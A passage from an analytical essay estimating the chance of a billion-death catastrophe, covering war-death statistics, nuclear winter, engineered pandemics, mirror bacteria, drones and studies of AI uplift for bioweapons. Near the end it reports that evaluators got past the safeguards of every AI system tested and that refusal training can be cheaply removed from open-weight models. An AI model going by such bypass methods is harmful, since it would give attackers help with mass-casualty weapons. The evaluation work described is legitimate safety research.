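Clauset warned against using the billion-death figure as a prediction. He meant it to test whether the statistics of war could have been the same throughout history, and he concluded that they could not, because so long a period should have produced a war that large. But fewer than a billion people were alive until about 1800, so no earlier war could have killed that many. The absence of such a war is therefore weak evidence that the statistics of war were different in earlier centuries. A power law for war deaths must still fail at some size, because a war cannot kill more people than are alive.

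### What battle deaths leave out

Clauset's data exclude civilians. In the gigadeath wars that people fear, most of the dead would be civilians, including people who starved after a nuclear war. A billion battle deaths would require a billion combatants, or one in eight people alive, but the world's armed forces have fewer than 30 million people on active duty.

He had a good reason to count only battle deaths. The ratio of civilian to military deaths varies greatly from war to war, while states have counted dead soldiers in roughly the same way for two centuries. But to forecast a war with a billion dead, we have to convert total deaths into battle deaths. If one civilian dies for every combatant, a billion deaths include 500 million battle deaths, and the law gives about a 7 percent chance of such a war per century. If three civilians die for every combatant, which is closer to the ratio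 in the Second World War, a billion deaths include 250 million battle deaths, and the chance is about 10 percent.

The data also exclude civil wars, such as the Taiping Rebellion and the American Civil War, and massacres by a government of its own people. Even modern counts are incomplete by an unknown amount, so Vesco, Randahl and colleagues (2026), in *The underreported death toll of wars*, asked the people who compile the Uppsala figures to judge how far the reports they rely on are from the true numbers.

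### Two thousand years of conflict

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, avoided some of these exclusions. They collected data on 565 conflicts from AD 1 to 2015 with more than 3,000 victims each. They counted civilians and included civil wars and the mass killings under Stalin and Mao.

Cirillo and Taleb also accounted for the fact that a war can't kill more people than are alive. A power law with an exponent below 2, like Clauset's, implies that the average death toll of a war is infinite, which is impossible in a finite population. They therefore rescaled the death tolls, replacing each toll Y with L − H·log((H − Y)/(H − L)), where H is the number of people alive and L is the death toll of the smallest conflict counted. With 7.2 billion people alive, 75 million deaths become 75.4 million, but 7 billion become about 26 billion,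 and the death of everyone becomes infinity. They could then fit a power law with no upper limit to the rescaled tolls and convert the results back.

The average conflict, calculated this way, was at least 1.5 times as deadly as the average in the historical record. A short record usually misses the worst events a process can produce, so people who rely on it alone underestimate the danger. Cirillo and Taleb found that the result held even if a third of the conflicts were missing. They found no trend over the past 500 years in how often very large wars occurred.

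Cirillo and Taleb's data also contain a possible precedent for a gigadeath war, if wars are measured by the share of humanity they kill. By their figures, the Three Kingdoms period in third-century China killed 19 percent of the people then alive, which would be nearly 1.6 billion people today. But the period lasted for generations, and historians may have grouped many separate wars under one name, which Cirillo and Taleb say exaggerates the severity of ancient conflicts. The death tolls are also unreliable. Estimates in their sources for another Chinese war, the An Lushan rebellion of 755 to 763, range from 8 to 36 million deaths. Part of the apparent drop in population may have been an undercount, because there were fewer tax collectors to count people.

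### The dispute over the long peace

Great powers have not fought one another directly since the Korean War, and many scholars call the period since 1945 the long peace. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that nearly every kind of violence had declined, partly because of trade, democracy and changing moral attitudes. Cirillo and Taleb wrote partly to refute the claim that statistics prove that war has declined.

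Clauset used simulations to test whether the long peace could be due to chance. He defined a large war as one with at least 26,625 battle deaths, which covers the top quarter of the 95 wars on his list. A large war began every 6.2 years on average from 1823 to 1939, and every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. He then kept the date of each war but drew its size at random from the whole list, and repeated this many times. In 62 percent of these simulated histories, there was a period at least as long and as quiet as the one after 1940, although the simulation included no trend toward peace. The calm after the Second World War had "simply balanced the books" after the violence before it, he wrote in a passage quoted by University of Colorado Boulder (2018). By his calculation, the calm would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant trend.

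The test's failure to detect a change is weak evidence that nothing changed. Large wars began half as often after 1940 as before, and the test could not distinguish even that drop from chance. Clauset agrees that his results do not rule out a change, though they limit how large it could have been. He also finds convincing the evidence that democracy, alliances and trade reduce the risk of war.

Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Nygård reanalysed the same battle deaths in *Statistical Sightings of Better Angels* (2020) and reached partly different conclusions from Clauset's. They modelled the sizes of all the wars instead of concentrating on the largest, and found that wars most probably became smaller around 1950. Including all the wars gave them more data, but most of it concerns small wars, and a decline in wars that kill 5,000 people need not mean a lower risk of one that kills a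 billion.

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller took the opposite view in *Only the Dead* (2019). He counted how often states exchanged fire, relative to the number of pairs of states near enough or powerful enough to fight. By this measure, the Cold War was more violent than any period since 1800 apart from the world wars. The rate fell only around 2000.

The disagreement is partly about what to count. Pinker measured deaths relative to population because he wanted to know how likely a person was to die in a war. Clauset objected that this assumes every additional person adds equally to the violence everywhere, so that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen deadlier. Both measures are legitimate for their own purposes. A gigadeath is an absolute number, which favours Clauset's use of total deaths, but a world with more people also has more potential victims.

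Recent events do not support the optimists. Uppsala's researchers counted eight conflicts between states in 2025, up from two in 2023 and the most since their records began in 1946. The fighting in Ukraine in 2025 was more than three times as deadly as Clauset's threshold for a large war. But three bad years are too few to establish a trend, as are sixty good ones.

Even if the optimists are right and large wars are now, say, half as frequent, the estimated chance of a gigadeath only falls from 5 percent per century to 2.5 percent. Pinker himself wrote in 2012 that a war with a billion dead was extremely unlikely but not astronomically so, because he too accepted that war sizes follow a power law. Anyone who thinks the chance is negligible has to reject the power law for the largest wars.

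### One percent, or one in trillions

Stephen Clare, a researcher on conflict between great powers, extended the power law to human extinction. Under Braumoeller's version, any given war has a 3 in 10,000 chance of causing 8 billion battle deaths, and Clauset's exponent gives almost the same result. Clare combined two possibilities. If the risk of war has not changed, a war begins every two years and has a 0.06 percent chance of killing everyone. If the long peace is real, a war begins every five years and the chance is 0.03 percent.

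To weigh the two, Clare used the record of the great powers, which had fought each other about twice per century. That implies a 2 percent risk each year, and at that rate the chance of no such war in the 77 years after 1945 was 21 percent. The chance is 25 percent if the count starts after the Korean War, in which Chinese and American soldiers fought each other. Clare had begun with 65 percent confidence that the risk was constant, and he lowered it to 35 percent on this evidence. This gave him a 45 percent chance of a war between great powers before 2100, about a 10 percent chance of a war at least as bad as the Second World War, and about a 1 percent chance of a war that ended humanity.

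Vasco Grilo, who writes on catastrophic risk, replied that the last figure came from the choice of curve. For each year from 1816 to 2014, he took combatants' deaths as a share of world population, kept the worst tenth of the years, and fitted 111 kinds of curve to them. He assumed that half of all war deaths were combatants. Across the hundred best-fitting curves, the median annual chance of extinction through war was about 6 in 100 trillion. A power law alone gave 0.012 percent per year, almost exactly Clare's figure, so their data differed little.

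Clare conceded that his estimate was too high because he had ignored the curves that fall faster. But he could not believe that a war would cause extinction only once in 16 trillion years when the world has some 12,000 nuclear warheads and active research on biological weapons. He also objected that Grilo had treated each year as independent, although a bad year of war makes another more likely.

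Another objection was that Grilo should have averaged the curves instead of taking the median, because someone who does not know which curve is right should give weight to each. The few curves with high answers then dominate, and the average of the hundred is 0.13 percent per year, some 20 billion times the median. Grilo answered that one badly chosen curve can dominate an average. He also calculated that, for Clare's figure to be right, a war that killed a tenth of humanity in one year would need about a 15 percent chance of killing everyone. He found that far too high, while Clare thought it high but not ludicrous.

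The gap is smaller for a billion deaths, but the two estimates still differ by a factor of about 15,000. Grilo's median gives about a 1 in 29 million chance per year that war kills a tenth of humanity within that year. Clauset's law gives about a 1 in 1,900 chance per year of a war with a billion battle deaths, though the two events are not quite the same.

### Why more statistics would not settle it

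A billion deaths is sixty times the battle deaths of the largest war in Clauset's list. No recorded war falls between those two numbers, so curves that fit the known wars equally well can give very different probabilities for a war with a billion dead.

The data on past wars reveal little about the chance of a billion battle deaths, as a small change to Richardson's law shows. Suppose that something such as exhaustion, mutiny or the difficulty of supplying so many fronts begins to limit wars as they approach 100 million battle deaths. The chance of a war of at least x deaths is then multiplied by e^(−x/100 million). Over the 181 years of the data, the unchanged law predicts 0.83 wars as large as the Second World War and the altered one predicts 0.70. There was one, which is consistent with both. But the altered law lowers the chance of a billion battle deaths from 5 percent per century to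 about 1 in 420,000.

Distinguishing these curves from data alone would require many more world wars, but a theory of how wars grow might do it sooner. The political scientists Claudio Cioffi-Revilla and Manus Midlarsky suggested in 2004 that public pressure for peace and logistical complexity make the very largest wars rarer than a power law predicts. Both limits are plausible for a war fought by mass armies over years, but they would have little time to take effect in a nuclear exchange lasting a few hours.

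Clauset, who commented on a draft of Grilo's analysis, called such calculations fun but not science. He thought they might help people think about the causes of large wars, but that nobody should trust the numbers. The same caution applies to extrapolations of his own law.

### How wars grow

In the 2025 preprint *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues asked why a few wars become so large. A war can become large by being intense from the start, lasting a long time, or escalating. To measure escalation, they divided each year's battle deaths by the previous year's for wars from 1946 to 2008.

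Fighting was about as likely to grow as to shrink. Each additional year of war carried roughly a 10 percent risk that the annual death toll would double and a 1 percent risk that it would grow tenfold or more. Very large civil wars tended to shrink, perhaps because a single country has a limited population and rebels cannot raise taxes or conscript soldiers as states do. Wars between states showed no such tendency, however large they became.

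The researchers then built artificial wars by drawing a length, a first-year toll and a series of these yearly changes from the real data. For civil wars, the artificial sizes closely matched the real ones, but they no longer did when the researchers removed escalation.

The evidence on wars between states is thinner. It consists of 97 yearly changes from 18 wars, too few to build a separate model, so the researchers adapted the one for civil wars. They multiplied the opening death toll by twenty and, in the version that fitted best, let the fighting change twice a year. The adjusted model shows that escalation *could* produce Richardson's law. The researchers went further in the preprint, calling escalation a necessary and sufficient explanation of how large wars become large. In the version published in Science Advances in August, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2026) more cautiously call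 escalation without a brake "a plausible mechanism" for the law.

This modestly supports a long tail, since it gives a reason why wars between states might keep growing past the size at which civil wars subside. It also means a war's first year is a poor guide to its final toll. But none of the wars studied came near the size of the Second World War, so they would not have revealed anything that slows escalation only after tens of millions of deaths.

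Escalation also depends on who is fighting. Clare noted that a border war between India and China is far more dangerous than one between Belize and Guatemala, yet the simple model gives both the same chance of killing a billion people. The timing of wars depends on the parties too. *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval* (Okamoto, Yoshimoto and colleagues, 2023) measured how long each pair of states went between conflicts from 1816 to 2014. These gaps also follow a power law. Two states that have recently fought are therefore more likely to fight in the coming year than two that have been at peace for decades, even if wars worldwide seem to begin at random. Only a few pairs of states have the weapons to kill a billion people, and the average behaviour of the other pairs is weak evidence about them.

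### Are nuclear weapons already in the figures?

Clauset's data cover wars from the era of muskets to the era of hydrogen bombs. Over that period, world population grew about sixfold, and railways, aircraft and modern medicine changed how soldiers fought and died. Yet he could find no change in the statistics of war, and he told Nautilus that he did not know why. One possible explanation is that deadlier weapons also make leaders more cautious and defenders better prepared. If so, the pattern already includes the effect of new weapons, and there is no reason to raise the 5 percent because of them.

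Grilo took a similar view, noting that war deaths as a share of population show no clear trend since 1400, despite the weapons invented since then. He also cited an estimate that the area the world's nuclear arsenals could destroy in a first strike has fallen by 89 percent since 1962. But destroyable area is an imperfect measure of deaths, since an attacker can aim at cities and a smaller arsenal can still contain thousands of warheads.

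The argument from stability is good evidence about how often states go to war under the threat of nuclear weapons, but much weaker evidence about what happens if deterrence fails. The list covers 58 years with nuclear weapons, but its only nuclear attacks are Hiroshima and Nagasaki, at the end of a war already counted as the largest. Deterrence may have made great wars rarer but the next one much worse. If so, the record would look just as Clauset found it until the first large nuclear war.

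One of Grilo's critics argued that the same method, applied to the past two centuries of deaths from asteroid impacts, would put the chance of an impact that kills a billion people at practically zero. Nobody estimates the danger from asteroids that way, because craters and telescopes provide better evidence than death records do. Grilo replied that war has at least killed a noticeable share of humanity in recent times, so he is extrapolating much less far. That is true, but a billion deaths is still dozens of times the toll of the worst observed year. For nuclear war, too, there is direct physical evidence that the history of battle deaths leaves out: the number of warheads, where they would land, and what the smoke would do to harvests.

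## Which weapons could kill a billion people, and who can obtain them?

### Nuclear war and famine

Nuclear weapons are the only existing weapons for which scientists have modelled, step by step, how a billion people could die. Nine states had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026, of which about 9,745 were available for use, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), an annual count by SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm. Armed forces had deployed 4,012 with missiles and aircraft, and kept more than 2,000 on high alert. Russia and the United States owned about 83 percent of the usable warheads, and China had about 620. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that the usable total had grown by roughly 130 in a year.

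The explosions alone would probably kill fewer than a billion people. Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and colleagues estimated in 2022 that 4,400 weapons exploding over cities in seven countries would kill 360 million people directly. More than 5 billion others would then starve, through the following chain of events:

1. Bombs set cities alight, and the fires merge into firestorms.
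2. The firestorms lift soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out. Sunlight heats the soot and lifts it further, and it spreads around the world and stays up for years.
3. Less sunlight reaches the ground. In the worst case, farmland cools by more than the world did in the last ice age.
4. Harvests fail. The main crops yield 7 percent fewer calories with 5 million tonnes of soot, up to 50 percent fewer with 47 million, and about 90 percent fewer with 150 million.
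5. Countries stop exporting food, and people starve when the stores run out.

| Weapons on cities | Soot (million tonnes) | Killed directly | Starved by the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 250 of 50 kilotons | 27 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
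| 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

Every row describes a war between India and Pakistan except the last, which describes one between the United States, its allies, Russia and China. The famine figures assume a world population of 6.7 billion, as in 2010.

These figures depend on trade as well as soot. Xia's team assumed that all international food trade stops, that each country shares out its own food as efficiently as it can, and that people eat half the grain that now goes to livestock. If the whole world shared its food evenly, ate all the feed grain and wasted nothing, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot, but not if 90 percent of the crops were lost.

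Some of the wars in the table are also larger than today's arsenals would allow. India and Pakistan together have fewer than 400 warheads, and neither has tested a 100-kiloton weapon. The largest war involves more weapons than all nine nuclear-armed states have deployed, all aimed at cities. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review requested by the US Congress, suggested that a state would more likely use about half its arsenal, and took 2,000 warheads as the baseline for a large war. Many of those would hit military targets away from cities. But if soot rises in proportion to the number of bombs that hit cities, 1,400 such bombs would still produce about 47 million tonnes of soot.

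### The dispute over soot

Scientists at Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, which design American nuclear weapons, doubt that so much soot would rise so high. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated a war with a hundred 15-kiloton bombs and found no nuclear winter in any of their simulations. When they placed 5 million tonnes of soot high in the atmosphere, they got about as much cooling as earlier researchers had. But the fires they simulated produced only 3.7 million tonnes, and nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where rain soon removes it.

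Alan Robock, a co-author of Xia's study, and colleagues objected that the simulated city held too little fuel and that the simulation ignored the heat water vapour releases when it condenses into cloud. This heat helps drive smoke upward. In their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, the Los Alamos researchers added simulations with other amounts of fuel but agreed that the point about clouds needed more work. Nathaniel Tarshish and David Romps found in 2022 that moist plumes rose much higher than dry ones, and they advised against using dry simulations to study firestorms.

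The Livermore study, *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), suggests why results differ so much. If 10 kilograms of material burned on each square metre, the soot soon fell back and the world did not cool. If 160 kilograms per square metre burned in a hundred simultaneous firestorms, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface. The soot affected sunlight for about four years, compared with 8 to 15 years in earlier models.

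Both laboratories modelled only the smallest war in the table, which even Xia's team expected to kill fewer than 300 million people, so the laboratories' results are only indirect evidence about wars that might kill a billion.

The Academies did no modelling and did not judge which side was right. They left out radioactive fallout, and were least certain about how cities would burn and how people would respond. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, notes that university scientists generally predict severe cooling while weapons laboratories play it down, and argues that institutional interests shape the dispute. The laboratories do have an interest in nuclear weapons being useful, and many of their opponents want disarmament, but scientists can measure how much fuel a modern city contains whatever anyone's motives are. A United Nations panel plans to publish its own assessment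 in 2027.

The largest war would still kill more than a billion people even if Xia's estimate of famine deaths were far too high. If explosions killed 360 million people, the total would reach a billion once famine killed another 640 million, about an eighth of the number the team calculated. The calculation also leaves out deaths from lost fuel, fertiliser and medicine. There would be less room for error in a war with fewer weapons used on cities.

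Only Russia and the United States have enough nuclear weapons to plausibly kill a billion people even if the soot estimates are much too high. If those estimates are right, a few hundred weapons used on crowded cities would be enough, and China has that many. A terrorist group with one bomb would kill far fewer people. The Hiroshima bomb killed about 140,000 people by the end of 1945, so a billion deaths would take about 7,000 such attacks. Making a bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, and no terrorist group is known to have produced either. A group might still cause a far larger disaster if its attack started a war between nuclear states.

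### Engineered pandemics

Unlike a bomb, a contagious disease keeps spreading after the attack. If each infected person infects two others, one case leads to a billion new cases by the 30th round of infection. The attacker does not need a large stockpile or a missile for every city, so many writers think an engineered pandemic is the most likely way for a small group to kill on this scale.

To kill a billion people, a disease must both spread widely and kill a large enough share of those it infects. In the standard model of an epidemic, a disease that each infected person passes to two others eventually infects about 80 percent of a population that has no immunity and does nothing to protect itself. That would be 6.6 billion people today, so the disease would have to kill about 15 percent of them to cause a billion deaths. If each infected person passed it to only 1.5 others, 58 percent of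 the population would catch it, and it would have to kill about 21 percent of them.

The 1918 influenza pandemic, the worst of the past century, killed far fewer than a billion people. Estimates commonly range from 17 to 100 million deaths, and the same share of today's population would be about 80 to 460 million. Earlier plagues may have killed a third or more of Europe's population, but people then did not know what caused the disease.

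A disease that quickly kills its victims, or makes them too ill to move, gives them less time to infect others, which tends to limit its spread. Biologists do not regard this as a firm law, and HIV, which can spread for years before the infected person falls ill, has killed more than 40 million people. An engineer might also try to combine traits that natural selection has not favoured. But changing one of an organism's traits often damages another, and a designer could not know how a new disease would spread among people without testing it on them.

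People also slow an epidemic by avoiding one another when they see neighbours dying, even without government orders. If each case would otherwise cause two more, preventing half of all infections stops the growth. Covid-19 vaccines were in use less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. A much deadlier disease would provoke stronger precautions, but it might also keep nurses, lorry drivers and power-station workers at home, and people would then die because services had failed.

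Nobody has a well-tested estimate of how many people an engineered pandemic would kill, because both the disease and the response to it are unknown. The amount of soot from a nuclear war is also uncertain, but physicists can simulate the fires that would produce it. States are the most likely to have the skill to engineer a pandemic. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people on biological weapons. But a contagious weapon could spread back to the country that released it, and a government would find it hard to vaccinate its whole population in secret.

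Governments and laboratories could also cause a pandemic by mistake. In 1977 an influenza strain appeared that was almost identical to one from the 1950s. Many scientists suspect that a vaccine trial or a laboratory accident released it, and by one common estimate it killed 700,000 people.

### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* about mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands, and all known organisms use the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. The scientists, some of whom had hoped to create mirror cells, argued that human immune systems might not recognise it, that the viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check could not attack it, and that it might infect people, animals and plants across the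 world.

If they are right, much of what protects people in an ordinary pandemic would not work. The bacterium could grow in soil and water, so keeping people apart would not stop it. It would also destroy crops. The group thought that making such a bacterium would take at least a decade and large investments, and asked researchers not to try and funders not to pay for it.

Meetings in Paris and Manchester discussed the question in 2025. In January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* cited mirror life when it set its Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of global danger, at 85 seconds to midnight.

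The forecast is open to serious doubt. Mirror bacteria could not digest much of what ordinary bacteria eat, and immune systems might recognise parts of them. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image molecules, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that mirror cells remained a distant prospect and that a ban should not stop work on the molecules, which could make useful medicines. A ban on mirror cells could allow that work if governments can draw a line between the molecules and living cells. Nobody can test the worst predictions safely, because the decisive experiment would be to make the organism. As long as only a few well-equipped laboratories could attempt to make one, an accident or a reckless research programme is more likely than an attack by a sect.

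### Nanotechnology

In de Garis's scenario, the asteroid colony is armed with a plague of tiny machines. The idea came from molecular nanotechnology. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "assemblers", machines the size of large molecules that would build objects atom by atom. Some would be able to copy themselves. Drexler calculated that if each copy took a thousand seconds, one machine would become 68 billion in ten hours. In less than two days, by his figures, the machines would outweigh the Earth if they did not run out of material first. He warned that such machines might escape and consume living things, an accident known as "grey goo".

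The arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out raw material, energy and heat. Robert Freitas, another nanotechnology researcher, calculated in 2000 that machines converting the world's living matter quickly would produce a great deal of waste heat. Machines slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4 °C would take about 20 months. People might detect them in that time, but would not necessarily be able to stop them.

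Drexler later withdrew much of the warning about accidents. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix argued that a molecular factory would not need free-roaming, self-copying machines. It could resemble a desktop appliance that stays in place and depends on specially prepared chemicals. Someone would have to design grey goo on purpose, and it would be hard to make and have little industrial use. They thought deliberate misuse was the greater danger, especially an arms race in cheap new weapons.

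No laboratory has built an assembler of the kind Drexler described. Chemists can fold DNA into tiny moving devices, and physicists can place single atoms on a surface, but neither method is close to producing a factory that copies itself. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that such machines could never work because atoms would stick to the tools that moved them. Drexler replied that living cells already build complicated structures from molecules. Cells show that molecular machines can copy themselves, but they do it in water, with a limited range of materials. Until someone shows how to build an assembler, there is no basis for estimating how many people one could kill or who could obtain it.

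### Drones

Small armed drones already exist, and software increasingly lets them find targets without a pilot. In *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film that the AI researcher Stuart Russell helped make, swarms of palm-sized drones identify people by their faces and kill them. Each drone kills only once, so the death toll depends on how many drones someone can build and deliver.

The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, reported in 2025 that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets. If 30 percent succeeded and each of those killed one person, killing a billion people would take about 3.3 billion drones. Ukraine made about 2.2 million drones in 2024, and at that rate making 3.3 billion would take about 1,500 years.

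Larger economies could do it faster. Phone makers ship more than a billion smartphones a year. At $500 each, the drones would cost about $1.7 trillion, less than the world's governments spent on their armed forces in 2024. But if each took up ten litres, they would fill a million shipping containers, enough to load about forty of the largest container ships. Trucks or aircraft would have to carry them close to the victims, because small drones fly only a few tens of kilometres. Other countries would probably notice the preparations, and people would go indoors after the first attacks.

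Only a very large industrial state could attempt to kill a billion people with drones, and the most likely candidates all have nuclear weapons or could build them. Unlike nuclear weapons, drones could kill selected people and leave cities standing. They could also contribute to a billion deaths indirectly by destroying power stations and ports or by enforcing a blockade.

### Skill that instructions cannot supply

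These weapons are hard to obtain for different reasons. Nuclear weapons require rare materials, and billions of drones require factories. A biological weapon would need far less equipment, so the main barrier may be skill. Many scholars argue that this barrier is higher than it looks because much of the necessary knowledge is tacit, meaning that people learn it through practice and cannot fully write it down.

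The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied the idea to nuclear weapons in 1995. They found that designers relied on judgement developed through years of work and testing, and that states copying an existing bomb still had to solve many problems again. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) makes a similar case about biological weapons. Even the Soviet and American programmes had trouble reproducing their own results at a new site unless experienced staff moved there too. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect with money and trained scientists, failed to make an effective biological weapon.

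These difficulties slow people down but do not permanently stop them, because a patient group can gain tacit knowledge through practice. Companies also sell kits and services that replace work that once required an expert. Since 2023, governments and AI developers have also worried that an AI system could act as a tutor that answers questions, looks at photographs of failed experiments and suggests what to try next. They call the extra ability a person gains this way "uplift", and measure it against what the same person could do with other tools, usually an ordinary internet search.

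### What AI adds for novices

AI helps novices a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little or no biology experience difficult questions and computer tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5 percent with the internet alone and more than 17 percent with AI. Novices with AI outperformed experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. The AI systems often did even better alone, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

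The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a similar gain in written planning. Non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory procedure (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The institute also says novices in its own studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI help, but it does not give the success rate or say how a comparison group did.

The evidence from laboratories is weaker. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot that Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos ran with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. The results tended to favour AI, but ten people were too few to show a reliable difference.

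Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a much larger trial. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models, whose developers had switched off the safety filters. For eight weeks, the novices worked without a teacher on harmless tasks that resemble some steps in making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

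Such small numbers can't show that AI made no difference. The trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Among people with AI, 69 percent succeeded at keeping cells alive, compared with 55 percent of those without it, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, which fits the idea that people learn manual skills better by watching than by reading.

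If AI raised the chance of success 1.4-fold at each of three independent steps, it would nearly triple the chance of completing all three. But in the trial, the estimated improvement for the three core tasks together was only 1.3-fold, and even that was uncertain.

The study's most relevant finding on tacit knowledge is that nine of the 153 novices across both groups completed the core tasks in eight weeks without a teacher. More than half of those without AI learned to keep cells alive, although the researchers had expected this to be difficult. So some determined beginners can acquire part of the skill by themselves. But Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and did not ask anyone to combine the results into a complete project. A secret group would have to complete the whole project without this help, and would still need a disease able to kill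 on a vast scale.

The trial also used AI models from the summer of 2025, which are now well behind the best. Newer models make fewer mistakes, and users have had more practice, so the 2.62 limit applies to the models and novices in the trial.

### Plans and thresholds

In other studies, people write plans and experts grade them, which is cheaper and safer than laboratory work. In 2024 the RAND Corporation found no significant difference between the plans of teams with and without AI, but its study had only 15 teams and used models from the summer of 2023. Amazon ran a larger study two years later, which Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. Some participants planned from scratch with AI, some used ordinary internet search, and others drafted a plan without AI and revised it with AI the next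 day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which participants had used AI. They confirmed a material improvement only for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.

Radiological weapons could contaminate a district but not kill a billion people. Amazon's scenarios also used a threshold of 100 casualties, one ten-millionth of a billion. That threshold is sensible for a company deciding whether to release a product, but even a clear finding of uplift in such a study would show little about the risk of killing a billion people.

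A trial's result also depends on what the model is compared with. In a small trial in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), novices had five hours to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus. Reflection compared its new model, Beam, with Kimi K3, a Chinese model that people could already use. The result was not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Even a larger trial like this would measure only what Beam adds to Kimi K3. If every developer compared its model with the latest rival, each release could appear to add little while the help available to everyone kept growing.

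### Trained people and well-funded groups

Novices are the most numerous potential attackers but may not be the most dangerous. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that lone actors mostly gain information from AI and remain limited by their hands-on skills, while organised groups can divide the work among people with different skills. States may gain proportionally less because they already have experts, but even a small improvement could matter more for them. The review also warns against comparing uplift figures from written tests with those from laboratories.

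Developers' own tests suggest that experts benefit too. In Anthropic's trials of its model Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates did a planning task scored from 0 to 1. Those with the model scored 0.64, and those with only the internet scored 0.37. Graders considered none of the plans fully workable. The two laboratory trials tested only beginners, so they cannot show whether experts would turn better plans into better results.

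Anthropic uses two levels to rate how much an AI model could help people make chemical or biological weapons. At the lower level, a model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. At the higher level, it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The higher level matters more in gigadeath scenarios because existing immunity, vaccines and treatments would limit many known diseases. Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 at the lower level but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic reached the same overall conclusion about its successor, Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty.

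Anthropic has an interest in the result when it judges its own product, although in this case it admitted to a substantial danger. The outside *Review of the CB risk determination* for Mythos 5.1 urged Anthropic to develop new tests for the higher level, run larger trials with people and commission independent assessments. The reviewers said Anthropic had last introduced an automated test for that level in May 2026, with an earlier model.

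Safeguards now largely determine who can get this help. The UK AI Security Institute got past the safeguards on every system it tested, though its experts needed ten minutes for an attack on one model and more than seven hours for an attack on another released six months later. Anyone can download an open-weight model and cheaply remove its training to refuse. The institute estimated that in 2025 such models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If a similar gap persists, safeguards on closed models can keep a dangerous ability out of general reach for less than a year, unless developers of open models find a way to keep that ability out of their models.

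## Would a dictator or a government kill on this scale?

Governments carried out nearly all the largest killings of the twentieth century, and nine governments now have nuclear weapons. No terrorist group has killed more than a few thousand people in a single attack. But any forecast also has to account for the fact that no leader has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although nuclear-armed leaders could have killed on a far larger scale.

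### Democide

The political scientist R. J. Rummel coined the word "democide" for the intentional killing of unarmed people by a government. It covers genocide, massacres, executions without trial, deaths in labour camps, deliberate famines and the bombing of civilians, but not the deaths of soldiers in battle. In *20th Century Democide*, he estimated that governments killed nearly 170 million people this way between 1900 and 1987, more than four times as many as died in battle.

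Rummel collected more than 8,100 estimates from over a thousand sources, covering 219 regimes and groups. For each one he worked out the lowest and highest plausible tolls, chose a cautious figure in between, and added up the results. If the highest tolls were all correct, the total would be near 360 million. He later added 38 million deaths by counting the Chinese famine of 1958 to 1962 as democide, and another 50 million for colonial rule. On his website, *20th Century Democide*, he put the revised total for the century at 262 million.

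A third of that total depends on those two decisions. Whether a famine counts as a killing depends on what the rulers knew and wanted, and historians still disagree about what Mao Zedong intended. The genocide scholar Barbara Harff admired Rummel's thoroughness but thought he nearly always chose numbers close to the highest guesses. *Tito's Slaughterhouse* (Tomislav Dulić, 2004) compared Rummel's figures for communist Yugoslavia with demographic research and found them much too high, because many came from hearsay and biased writers.

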